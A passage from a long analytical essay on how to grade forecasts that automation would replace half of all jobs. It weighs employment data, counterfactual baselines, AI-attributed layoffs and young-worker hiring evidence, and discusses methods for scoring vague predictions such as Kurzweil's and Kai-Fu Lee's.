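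Once the full model includes the other scores, a higher Oxford probability goes with lower unemployment risk, the opposite of what the ranking implies. Frank and colleagues say their study does not establish cause. Their results are a good reason to look at dismissals as well as employment, but they don't support the Oxford ranking on its own.

### How far the high-risk jobs were from disappearing

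In all three direct tests of Frey and Osborne's or the OECD's risk estimates, jobs marked risky either grew more slowly than those marked safe or shrank while the others grew. The gap can be expressed as how long risky jobs would take, at the same pace, to halve relative to the comparison group.

| Test | Risky jobs | Comparison jobs | Time to halve relative to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% (all other jobs) | About 110 years |
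| OECD, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% (safer half) | About 45 years |
| Broady and colleagues, 2019–24 | −3% | +8% (low risk) | About 32 years |

The top row is the most reliable, because the OECD and Chicago figures are unweighted averages and the Chicago sample is odd. The pace could also pick up, and Levanon's clerical figures suggest it may already have. But in none of the tests were occupations on course to disappear within the "decade or two" that Frey and Osborne had in mind. The ranking had some predictive skill, but knowing which jobs were routine would have given most of it.

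Steep declines do happen, but they are rare. Handel calculated that an occupation losing 25 percent of its jobs per decade would lose 44 percent in two decades, close to the 47 percent in the famous headline. From 1999 to 2018, 15 percent of occupations, which held 9 percent of jobs, declined at that rate. The occupations that shrank by more than 45 percent over those 19 years lost 4.4 million jobs in total, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999.

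Handel lists the 30 occupations with the largest job losses. Eight of them, including data entry keyers, file clerks, switchboard operators and sewing machine operators, were among the 37 that the Oxford group labelled automatable in 2013. None of the 33 occupations labelled safe is on the list. The labels sorted these occupations impressively well, but much of the decline had already happened when the group met. The labellers may have recognised jobs that were visibly disappearing, which would also explain why their ranking overlaps so heavily with the measure of routine work.

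Telemarketers, who are also on Handel's list, came closest to what the headlines described. Frey and Osborne had given them a 0.99 probability of automation. Their number fell by 51 percent between 2008 and 2018 and, in the Chicago data, by another 51 percent between 2019 and 2024. But the bureau's researchers attributed most of the earlier fall to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls. A grader can count telemarketers as a success for the Oxford ranking without knowing how many of those jobs were lost to automation.

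## Grading by employment: how many jobs were lost to automation?

Most people who hear that machines will replace half of all jobs probably take it to mean that half of the jobs will disappear. A grader who uses that meaning has to count the jobs when the prediction was made and at the deadline, then work out how much of the difference automation caused, which is the hard part.

One reason to grade by employment is that anyone who tells television viewers that half of jobs will be replaced knows they will think of their livelihoods. A speaker who means only that machines will be able to do the work can say that. Official job counts are also hard to manipulate. In a task test, the grader picks the pass rate and the cut-off, and either choice can reverse the verdict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts payrolls every month under its own published rules, and it has no stake in whether Kai-Fu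 Lee was right.

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied this method to Frey and Osborne. ITIF's *Oops* noted that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013 and that unemployment was 3.7 percent. It treated the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses, as many people who saw the headlines did, though Frey and Osborne had made no such forecast. It also compared two occupations from opposite ends of their list. Employment of insurance underwriters, ranked among the most at risk, grew by 16.4 percent between 2013 and the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, ranked the safest, fell by 8.9 percent.

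Only nine of the twenty years had passed, but a grader can already check whether employment was on course. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts total employment, including the self-employed, at 141.9 million jobs in 2010 and 170.0 million in 2024. If 47 percent of the 2010 jobs had been disappearing at a steady rate over 20 years, with nothing to replace them, the total in 2024 would have been

141.9 × 0.53^(14/20) ≈ 91 million

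As a forecast of net employment, the 47 percent figure is failing badly. Actual employment was 79 million higher than it implied, and errors in the statistics could not explain a gap that large.

Such a forecast was extreme. A fall of 47 percent in 20 years means losing about 27 percent per decade, and Handel's study for the BLS found that only 15 percent of occupations, holding 9 percent of jobs, shrank by at least 25 percent per decade. Half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent per decade. Steep declines were more common in small occupations. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, 13 percent of jobs were in ones that shrank by at least 25 percent per decade, compared with 5 percent among occupations with more than 250,000 workers.

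Lee's ten-year deadline would require an even rarer rate of job loss. Handel found that only 21 occupations, with 1 percent of all jobs, lost at least half their workers per decade. For net employment to halve by 2027, the whole economy would have had to lose jobs as fast as those few occupations did during a period that included the spread of the internet and a severe recession.

This benchmark measures how bold a forecast is, and a bold forecast can still come true. A new technology might break the pattern of the previous twenty years, as the forecasters expected. Handel's rates are also net, so an occupation that lost 30 percent of its jobs to software and regained as many from new customers appears unchanged in his table.

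ITIF's argument has the same weakness. ITIF cited the 16 million new jobs and concluded that the robots certainly "did not lead to fewer jobs". The figure does not support this, because a growing population would have added jobs with or without robots. Supporting the claim requires an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without robots, which ITIF did not offer.

### How machines can take a fifth of jobs while employment rises

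Imagine a country with 100 million jobs, where machines take over the work of 20 million people within ten years while other things also happen.

| Cause | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Machines take over existing work | −20 million |
| Foreign suppliers replace domestic ones | −2 million |
| Employers create new tasks around the machines | +8 million |
| Lower prices bring in more customers | +9 million |
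| A larger population buys more | +12 million |
| **Net change** | **+7 million** |

Employment ends at 107 million, higher than before, even though gross displacement was 20 percent. Without automation, there would have been no losses to machines and no gains from new tasks and lower prices, and employment would have reached 110 million. Relative to that counterfactual, automation reduced employment by 3 million jobs, or 2.7 percent.

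Suppose that 14 million of the 20 million jobs disappeared through attrition, meaning that workers retired or quit and employers left their posts empty. Only 6 million people were laid off, so an observer who counted layoffs would report that machines had replaced 6 percent of jobs. Observers of the same decade could therefore answer 20 percent, 6 percent, 2.7 percent or "none, employment grew".

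"Replace" is closest to the gross figure, since a job that a machine took over was replaced even if another employer created a new job. No statistical office counts gross displacement by automation, so a grader has to infer it.

The gains in the table are easy to overlook because they often occur inside the occupations that forecasters expect to shrink. Handel's example of new tasks is legal work, where document-review software may give lawyers more time for other things instead of reducing the number of lawyers. The "lump of labour fallacy" is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, and Handel argues that people make the same mistake about single occupations. Lower prices can also create work that nobody was doing before. For example, automated investment services may advise people who could never have afforded a human adviser, so they do an adviser's work without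 replacing one.

Handel warns that partial automation can increase employment while the market for a product is growing, but that once demand levels off, further automation reduces employment. A grader who finds employment rising early in the forecast window should not assume that the rise will last.

Trade complicates the attribution of job losses because it often depends on technology. A bank can move its call centre abroad only because digital communications are cheap. Handel lists such offshoring among the effects of older computing, separate from robots and AI. A grader should leave those jobs out when the claim is about AI, but could reasonably include them when it is about "technology".

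### Estimating employment without automation

The simplest baseline extends an earlier trend. Total US employment grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. At that pace it would have reached 175.7 million in 2024, which is 5.7 million more than the actual figure, and a grader might attribute the shortfall to automation. But 2010 was the bottom of a slump. From 2007, the last peak before the recession, to 2019, employment grew by 0.7 percent a year, which gives a 2024 baseline of 168.3 million. Actual employment was 1.7 million above that, so whether there is a shortfall at all depends on the year the trend starts.

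Extending a trend also assumes that population, trade and the business cycle will continue as before, but the American population is ageing and growing more slowly. Largely for that reason, the bureau projects that employment will grow by only 3.1 percent from 2024 to 2034, after growing by 13.0 percent in the previous decade. If that projection is exactly right, a grader in 2034 who extends the 2014–24 trend would find nearly 17 million fewer jobs than expected, and might blame AI for a shortfall caused largely by demographic change.

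The bureau's own projection is a better baseline because it accounts for ageing, but it already includes some automation. Its economists assume that technology will change jobs at its historical pace, so a shortfall against the projection would measure only automation that went faster than usual. They have also begun to include AI in their projections for particular occupations. For example, they expect the number of customer service representatives to fall by about 154,000 by 2034, partly because of AI. If that happens, employment will match the projection and the grader will find no displacement.

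Recessions can hide automation in another way. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, AI may displace few workers in good years and many in the next recession, and a grader who corrects for the business cycle would attribute those layoffs to the recession.

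A different approach uses less exposed workers as the baseline. It assumes that without AI, exposed and unexposed jobs would have grown at the same rate, so that

shortfall = 1 − (exposed employment, as a multiple of its starting level) ÷ (unexposed employment, as a multiple of its starting level)

Comparing employment in the exposed and unexposed groups removes anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. But it overstates job losses when displaced workers move from the exposed group to the unexposed group. Suppose each group starts with 100 jobs, AI removes 10 from the exposed group, and those 10 workers find jobs in the other. The exposed group now has 90 jobs, 18 percent fewer than the unexposed group's 110, although total employment is still 200. The comparison would also miss losses that are equal in both groups, for example if AI reduced employment by 5 percent in each,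 perhaps because worried workers spent less.

Researchers can also control for industry, by comparing workers within one industry or by subtracting the growth that an industry's fortunes would predict, as Levanon did in his study of office jobs. This keeps a slump in mortgage lending from looking like the automation of loan officers. But it works only if automation does not change the size of the industry. If Lee's lending app put ordinary banks out of business, all their jobs would disappear together, and the control would remove the loss that Lee had predicted.

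### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Asking employers why they cut jobs avoids the need for a baseline. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman's Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total equals 0.12 percent of the jobs in 2024.

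The count includes only cases where a company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. It misses hiring freezes, vacancies that a manager never advertises, and teams that shrink as people leave. In the imaginary country above, a perfect count of layoffs would have missed 14 million of the 20 million jobs that machines took over. Real companies also don't have to give a reason for layoffs, so AI could have removed several times as many jobs as the count includes.

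Some of the 208,000 may not be cases of automation. A company that hired too many people may cite AI instead, because that probably sounds better to shareholders. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, has said that the money for a role may be going to AI even where AI is not doing the work. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for computing can truthfully name AI as the cause, even though no machine has replaced any of them.

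Challenger's monthly figures also vary too much to measure a steady process. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for 1,265 in October. The number rose to 20,992 in November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, from the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). These swings more likely reflect the timing of a few large announcements than changes in what AI can do.

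The trend is clearer over longer periods. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025). Total announced cuts fell 41 percent to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), so AI's share rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent. Part of that rise came from the drop in total cuts, since government cuts fell 92 percent after a year of mass dismissals.

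Announced job cuts are plans that may take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, relying on automation. Someone grading a prediction with a 2027 deadline should count only the jobs cut by then.

#### Surveys of workers and employers

Surveys of displaced workers cover dismissals that never make the news. Every two years the US government asks a large sample of households whether anyone lost a job in the previous three years because a workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. Interviewers do not ask whether a machine took over the work, and many of those who lost jobs would not know, because after a reorganisation it is hard to tell whether the cause was software, a budget cut or a foreign supplier.

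Such surveys are better for measuring what happens to people after they lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that AI-related layoffs hurt workers aged 35 and older the most, and that these workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job.

Employer surveys can reach firms that cut staff without announcing it. Managers know better than their former employees why a post is empty, but they too have to guess how many people they would have hired without AI. Their answers also depend on the wording of the question. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI "in any business function", a broader question than before, so its current figure of 25 percent of businesses cannot be compared directly with older ones. Even if every firm that uses AI answered accurately, the survey would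 not count jobs lost at their competitors.

Workers expect far more job loss from AI than anyone has measured. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. If that were accurate for the whole workforce, about 34 million people would lose their jobs to AI by early 2028. Workers who used AI on the job put the chance at 25 percent, and those who used it for more hours worried more. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn what the technology can do by using it. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence of what AI can do, but not yet of job losses.

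#### Watching firms swap freelancers for software

Spending records show gross displacement more directly. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, an expense-management company that employs Stevens. More than half of the firms that were buying work through online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared were spending nothing there by mid-2025. Across the data, the marketplaces' share of company spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, AI spending rose by only three cents for each dollar that freelance spending fell.

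Some of this decline would have happened without AI, because Stevens selected firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022, and some of them would have finished their projects by 2025. The firms that spent the most on freelancers also had the most spending to cut. But AI spending rose sharply at the same firms, so substitution is a plausible explanation for much of the decline.

Stevens says his results do not show an overall loss of jobs. The firms may have hired employees to run the AI systems, and the freelancers may have found other clients. His study is good evidence that displacement happens, but it does not reliably show how much employment falls as a result.

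### Young workers

The evidence that AI is reducing employment is strongest for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

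Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Taking the less exposed jobs as the baseline gives

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

so employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Workers in their late thirties and forties showed no comparable gap.

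The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, so a grader who counted only layoffs would have missed it. If automation is the cause, this is the clearest case so far of it reducing employment through vacancies that employers never fill.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have one good piece of evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment. They used records of how people use Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly ask it for help. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no such pattern in the second. A rise in interest rates would not obviously produce this difference.

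Other results weaken the case. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, although the gap had closed by late 2022. In a related comparison between the most and least exposed occupations, the difference in growth for young workers was 18 percentage points. It fell to 9 points after the economists controlled for the share of people in each occupation who had been to college. With further controls for interest rates and remote work it was 8 points, which could be chance. The education control is hard to interpret. A weak market for graduates might explain the gap without AI, but if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the control removes part of AI's effect. The ADP sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed jobs than the country as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues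 describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, SIEPR, says other researchers have reported similar falls in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in Britain and the United States. The falls began in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so something else may have started them. A general hiring slump is one possible cause, but on its own it doesn't explain the ADP data well, because young workers' employment in the less exposed jobs grew by a tenth.

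Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job advertisements or on the rate at which American workers lost or left their jobs. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out job losses on the scale imagined in public debate. The conflict with the ADP study is smaller than it seems, because Hartley and colleagues tested workers of all ages together, and a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties would barely change the average. The two teams also interpret the same study of unemployment claims in California differently. Hartley and colleagues cite it as support for finding no effect, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

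If AI caused the entire 19 percent gap, the shortfall would be about 12 of every 100 jobs among workers aged 22 to 25, since the exposed occupations held about 57 percent of that group's jobs in 2022. The group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss would be at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. That would matter a great deal to a new graduate, but it is far less than half of all jobs.

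### US employment at the end of 2026

The American labour market has weakened without shrinking much. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the previous year.

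Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought it was excellent, arguing that the economy cannot create many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. Someone worried about AI could answer that people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, and that some may have stopped because employers no longer hire beginners. Telling the two explanations apart requires a baseline for both the size of the labour force and the number of jobs.

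AI is also adding jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction that serve data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give the net change in jobs, because the layoffs are a count of announcements and the construction figure is an estimate against a baseline. The construction work also ends when builders finish the data centres.

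As of June, the bank's model estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. The bank's August report, quoted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), called the effects on hiring visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". The estimated loss amounts to 132,000 jobs a year, or less than a tenth of one percent of employment, and at that rate it would take more than 600 years to remove half of all jobs.

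The payroll survey is too imprecise to confirm or refute the small monthly job loss that Goldman attributes to AI. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) first put October's gain at 165,000 jobs. A month later, the bureau lowered its September and October figures by a combined 78,000, about seven times Goldman's estimate.

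## Scoring a claim that gave no probability, or declining to score it

Kai-Fu Lee said only that machines would "probably" replace half of all jobs. Even after settling whether that happened, a grader can't compute a Brier score without a probability from Lee. The grader can decline to score the claim or estimate the probability he meant by "probably", and people who study forecasts disagree about which is better.

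### The case for declining

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner complain about "vague verbiage", meaning words like "could" and phrases like "a serious possibility". Someone who forecasts in these terms can never be wrong. A commentator who warns that a currency could well collapse can take credit if it does, and can point out that he only said "could" if it doesn't. A score for him would mostly measure the grader's guess about what he meant. A generous guess would also be unfair to forecasters who gave probabilities, because it would reward him for a risk he never took.

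Tetlock and Gardner use as their worked example a remark by Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, who told USA Today in 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting "any significant market share". The programmer Dan Luu, in a 2022 review of futurists' predictions, cites this as a famous example of an incorrect prediction, and most people would agree. Tetlock and Gardner are less sure, because Ballmer gave no date and did not say how large a share would be significant, or whether he meant smartphones or all phones, in America or everywhere. By 2013 about 40 percent of American smartphone owners had an iPhone, but it made up only about 6 percent of mobile phones sold worldwide. Later in the same answer, in a part people rarely quote, Ballmer guessed that Apple might get 2 or 3 percent of all phones sold. The 2013 share was at least twice that, but his guess was not absurd.

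Ballmer was clear about the probability, which he put at zero. What defeats the grader is the event. Lee's sentence is vague about both.

Luu also declined to give accuracy figures to some forecasters, including the well-known futurists John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, because their predictions were mostly too vague. He found that futurists often make vague predictions and then claim credit if anything vaguely similar happens. A grader who searches for a reading that fits the facts gives them that same credit.

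### The case for scoring anyway

Refusing to score vague forecasts gives forecasters the protection that made vagueness attractive. People still act on these forecasts. National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies, contain phrases such as "not likely to be a major driver of violence", and officials plan around them. Afterwards somebody decides whether the estimate was right, if only from memory. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, reported that many intelligence professionals preferred this kind of critical review to measurement. The researchers objected that in other complex fields, experts who assess themselves only by critical review often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

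Dropping vague claims also distorts the remaining record. Suppose a futurist wrote in 1990 that people "will" commute by flying car and that phones "may well" replace cameras. If the grader drops the second prediction because "may well" is unfalsifiable, only her confident failure counts, and she looks more reckless than she was.

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) reports that people who wrote forecasting documents defended vague wording. They said that a phrase like "backing down" expresses something a checkable criterion would lose, and that numbers suggest a precision they don't have. Mellers, Tetlock and Zeckhauser, with other colleagues, tested the claim about numbers on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. They rounded each numerical probability to match a common verbal category, and the forecasts became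 less accurate. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for numbers, but it also means that someone grading old remarks may be missing information. A speaker who said "probably" may have had a finer judgement in mind, and nobody can recover it now.

### What "probably" means to readers

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 percent, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

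In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed that "probable" should mean 75 percent, give or take about 12. The US intelligence agencies' current standard puts "probable" and "likely" at 55 to 80 percent, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for 66 to 100 percent. Lee was not following any of these scales.

Readers differ more when they have no scale in front of them. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom in which people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. In the 1970s, researchers asked 23 NATO officers to put percentages on such phrases. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely about most of the others. In 1986 Thomas Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox showed that people also give the same word a higher number when the event is common. Someone who finds mass unemployment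 hard to imagine may therefore read Lee's "probably" as a weaker claim than someone who expects it would.

### Inferring a probability from several readers

Lehner and colleagues treated this disagreement as something to measure. They took 14 published documents about international politics, nine of them from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two declassified National Intelligence Estimates. Their method had four steps:

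1. They listed every unconditional forecast in each document, keeping the original wording even when it was hopelessly vague.
2. They gave the document and the list to several readers, who wrote down the probability that the text implied, whatever they believed themselves. The researchers averaged these inferred probabilities.
3. They gave the events, reworded in the past tense, to other people who had not seen the document or the probabilities. These graders researched each event and rated it on a five-point scale from true to false.
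4. They compared the averaged probabilities with the outcomes, using the same measures as for any numerical forecast.

For 236 of the 237 forecasts, most readers were willing to name a probability. Among the three who read all the forecasts, the agreement statistic was 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. But one reader's probabilities were on average nine points higher than another's.

Deciding what had happened was harder. When two graders both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time. If every grader is right with the same probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then

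chance of agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

which equals 0.79 when *a* is about 0.88. A grader who had researched the event would still be wrong about one time in eight. In one estimate the analysts had written that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers put the implied probability that Turkey would do so at 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50, and the two graders then disagreed about whether it had. The researchers left the forecast unscored, along with 49 others.

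The accuracy results show what the method can and cannot do. The average gap between the inferred probability and the outcome was 0.36, which is poor, since anyone who always says 0.5 gets 0.50. Lehner and colleagues argue that this figure says little, because authors choose what to write about. They leave out near-certainties and mostly describe things that they expect to happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only her 0.75 forecasts would have an average gap of

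0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

This selection affects calibration less, and calibration was good. Of the 51 events to which readers assigned a probability of about 0.9, 41 happened. But measuring calibration requires many forecasts, so for a single claim like Lee's, the method only helps to turn the word he used into a number.

#### Readers who already know the outcome

Ideally the readers would not know how things turned out. Lehner and colleagues' readers judged 11 of the 14 documents years after the events, and only three at the start of the forecast period. If knowing the outcome had influenced them, the late judgements should have looked more accurate than the early ones, but they looked slightly less accurate.

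This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the early and late groups covered different documents. One of the three early documents, on Sudan, was easy to score well on because it contained 14 events that did not happen and that readers rated at 0.075 on average. A 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff also points the other way. He described an obscure nineteenth-century war to his subjects and told some of them how it ended. They rated that ending likelier than did subjects who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known.

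Lehner and colleagues advise including some readers who know nothing about the subject. A grader of automation claims could also remove the speaker's name and the date, but she can do little to hide from readers that half of all jobs have not disappeared.

### Scoring "probably" three ways

Suppose three readers take "probably" to mean 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. The grader works out a Brier score for each reading.

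| Reading of "probably" | Score if the claim fails | Score if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| **Average of the three scores** | **0.53** | **0.10** |

If the claim fails, its score lies between 0.30 and 0.81, depending on the reading. Every reading above one half scores worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 0.5, so the grader can safely report that the forecaster did worse than that. She cannot say whether he did worse than a rival who gave the same event 0.6 and scored 0.36, because he beats the rival under the mildest reading and loses under the other two.

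Lehner and colleagues averaged their readers' probabilities and scored the average. Here that gives a probability of 0.717 and, if the claim fails, a score of 0.51, slightly better than the 0.53 from scoring each reading and averaging the scores. The difference always equals the variance of the readings, so averaging first helps a forecaster more when readers disagree more. A grader who does not want to reward vagueness should score each reading and then average.

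Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to forecasts that state a lower and an upper probability. But they showed that no single-number score can encourage honest ranges the way the Brier score encourages honest probabilities, so it is better to publish the whole table than to invent a score for the range.

Averaging scores makes sense when the probability word is vague, but not when the event is. Suppose a claim is true if "replace" means that machines can do the work, and false if it means that the jobs have gone. At a probability of 0.7, the two Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.49. Their average, 0.29, would indicate a moderately bad forecast, which is wrong under either meaning. The grader should report both scores and state which meaning each one assumes.

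### Forecasters who grade themselves

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best test case for graders because he wrote down so many predictions. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009 in detail, and he later graded its predictions himself. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that in early 2010 Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct or "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October, according to Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he had graded 147 predictions, counting 127 as correct or essentially correct and three as wrong.

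For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the same book's forecasts into 172 statements and asked two groups of volunteers to rate them from "true" to "false". Luu later graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which drew on more than one book and ran up to 2019.

| Grader | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
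| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 | 7% |

The two volunteer groups rated the same statements on the same scale, and their results differed by 12 points. Kurzweil's October figure differed from theirs by at least 44 points. Disagreement among outsiders is a problem, but here it was much smaller than the effect of letting the forecaster grade his own predictions.

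Kurzweil got high marks by reading his own words generously. He counted phones in pockets and music players clipped to blouses as fulfilling his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He defended his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye by pointing out that some military units had them and that he had never said they would be common. But he was right to complain that critics picked a handful of failures from a list of well over a hundred predictions, a problem that grading the whole list would avoid.

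Rennie's best objection is to Kurzweil's claim, in a February 2005 talk, that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie noted that if smartphones count as the disappearance of the computer, it had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, because the BlackBerry smartphone had been on sale since 2002. This suggests that graders should reject any reading that made a forecast true on the day the speaker made it. If "replaced" means only that a machine does some part of a job, for example, half of all jobs had probably been replaced long before 2017.

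Self-grading can be more disciplined. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions and promised to review them publicly every New Year for 32 years (Brooks 2020). He is still his own judge, but the dates leave him less room to say that something has nearly happened. Lee had made no such arrangement when he judged his own forecast in 2024.

### Counting predictions and combining graders

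Kurzweil and Armstrong between them counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same book, because there is no single obvious way to divide a paragraph about the future into predictions. Armstrong's list included one prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50 percent on the passage, even though its only interesting prediction was wrong.

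Luu instead graded a compound prediction as a single claim. Kurzweil had written that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu found that only the book-sized computers had arrived and marked the whole sentence wrong. A grader who split it would have marked one of four predictions correct. Both rules are defensible, but a grader who picks one after seeing the results can change the hit rate a lot. Splitting also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Ten predictions that all depend on faster chips will tend to succeed or fail together, and so will 702 occupational probabilities from a single classifier.

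Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 (*Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, 2020). He sent volunteers 105 statements to rate, in random order so that fatigue would not always affect the same ones. About half of the ratings were an outright "false" and 12 percent an outright "true".

Luu objected that a share of ratings is not a share of predictions, especially when volunteers skip questions. Leaving out the four volunteers who skipped questions did not change the results, but the rest of his objection holds. Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, and only three of the 105 averages (3 percent) rounded to "true". Using the median rating instead gives 6 percent, and the most common rating gives 13 percent.

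The median is a better default than the average because a small minority of eccentric graders doesn't affect it. If eight graders rate a statement 1 for true and two rate it 5 for false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true", although eight of the ten had no doubts. It is also worth publishing how far the graders disagreed. In the 2019 exercise, the graders were unanimous on only five statements, and they judged Kurzweil wrong on all five.

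### Which predictions get graded

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work because people had told him to ignore long-range forecasts. He wanted writers who were famous for something other than being right, so he searched for the Big Three and took the names that came up. Arb left out their fiction and collected about a third of their essays, books and interviews.

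| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the fourth column and concluded that the record looked fine. Luu replied that a near miss is still a miss. Arb put near misses and truly ambiguous cases in one category, so Luu's preferred figure lies between the last two columns. Luu also thought that some of the successes were not predictions. For example, Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage in which the author only asked a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport.

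Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This rule is reasonable, but it means the grader set those deadlines.

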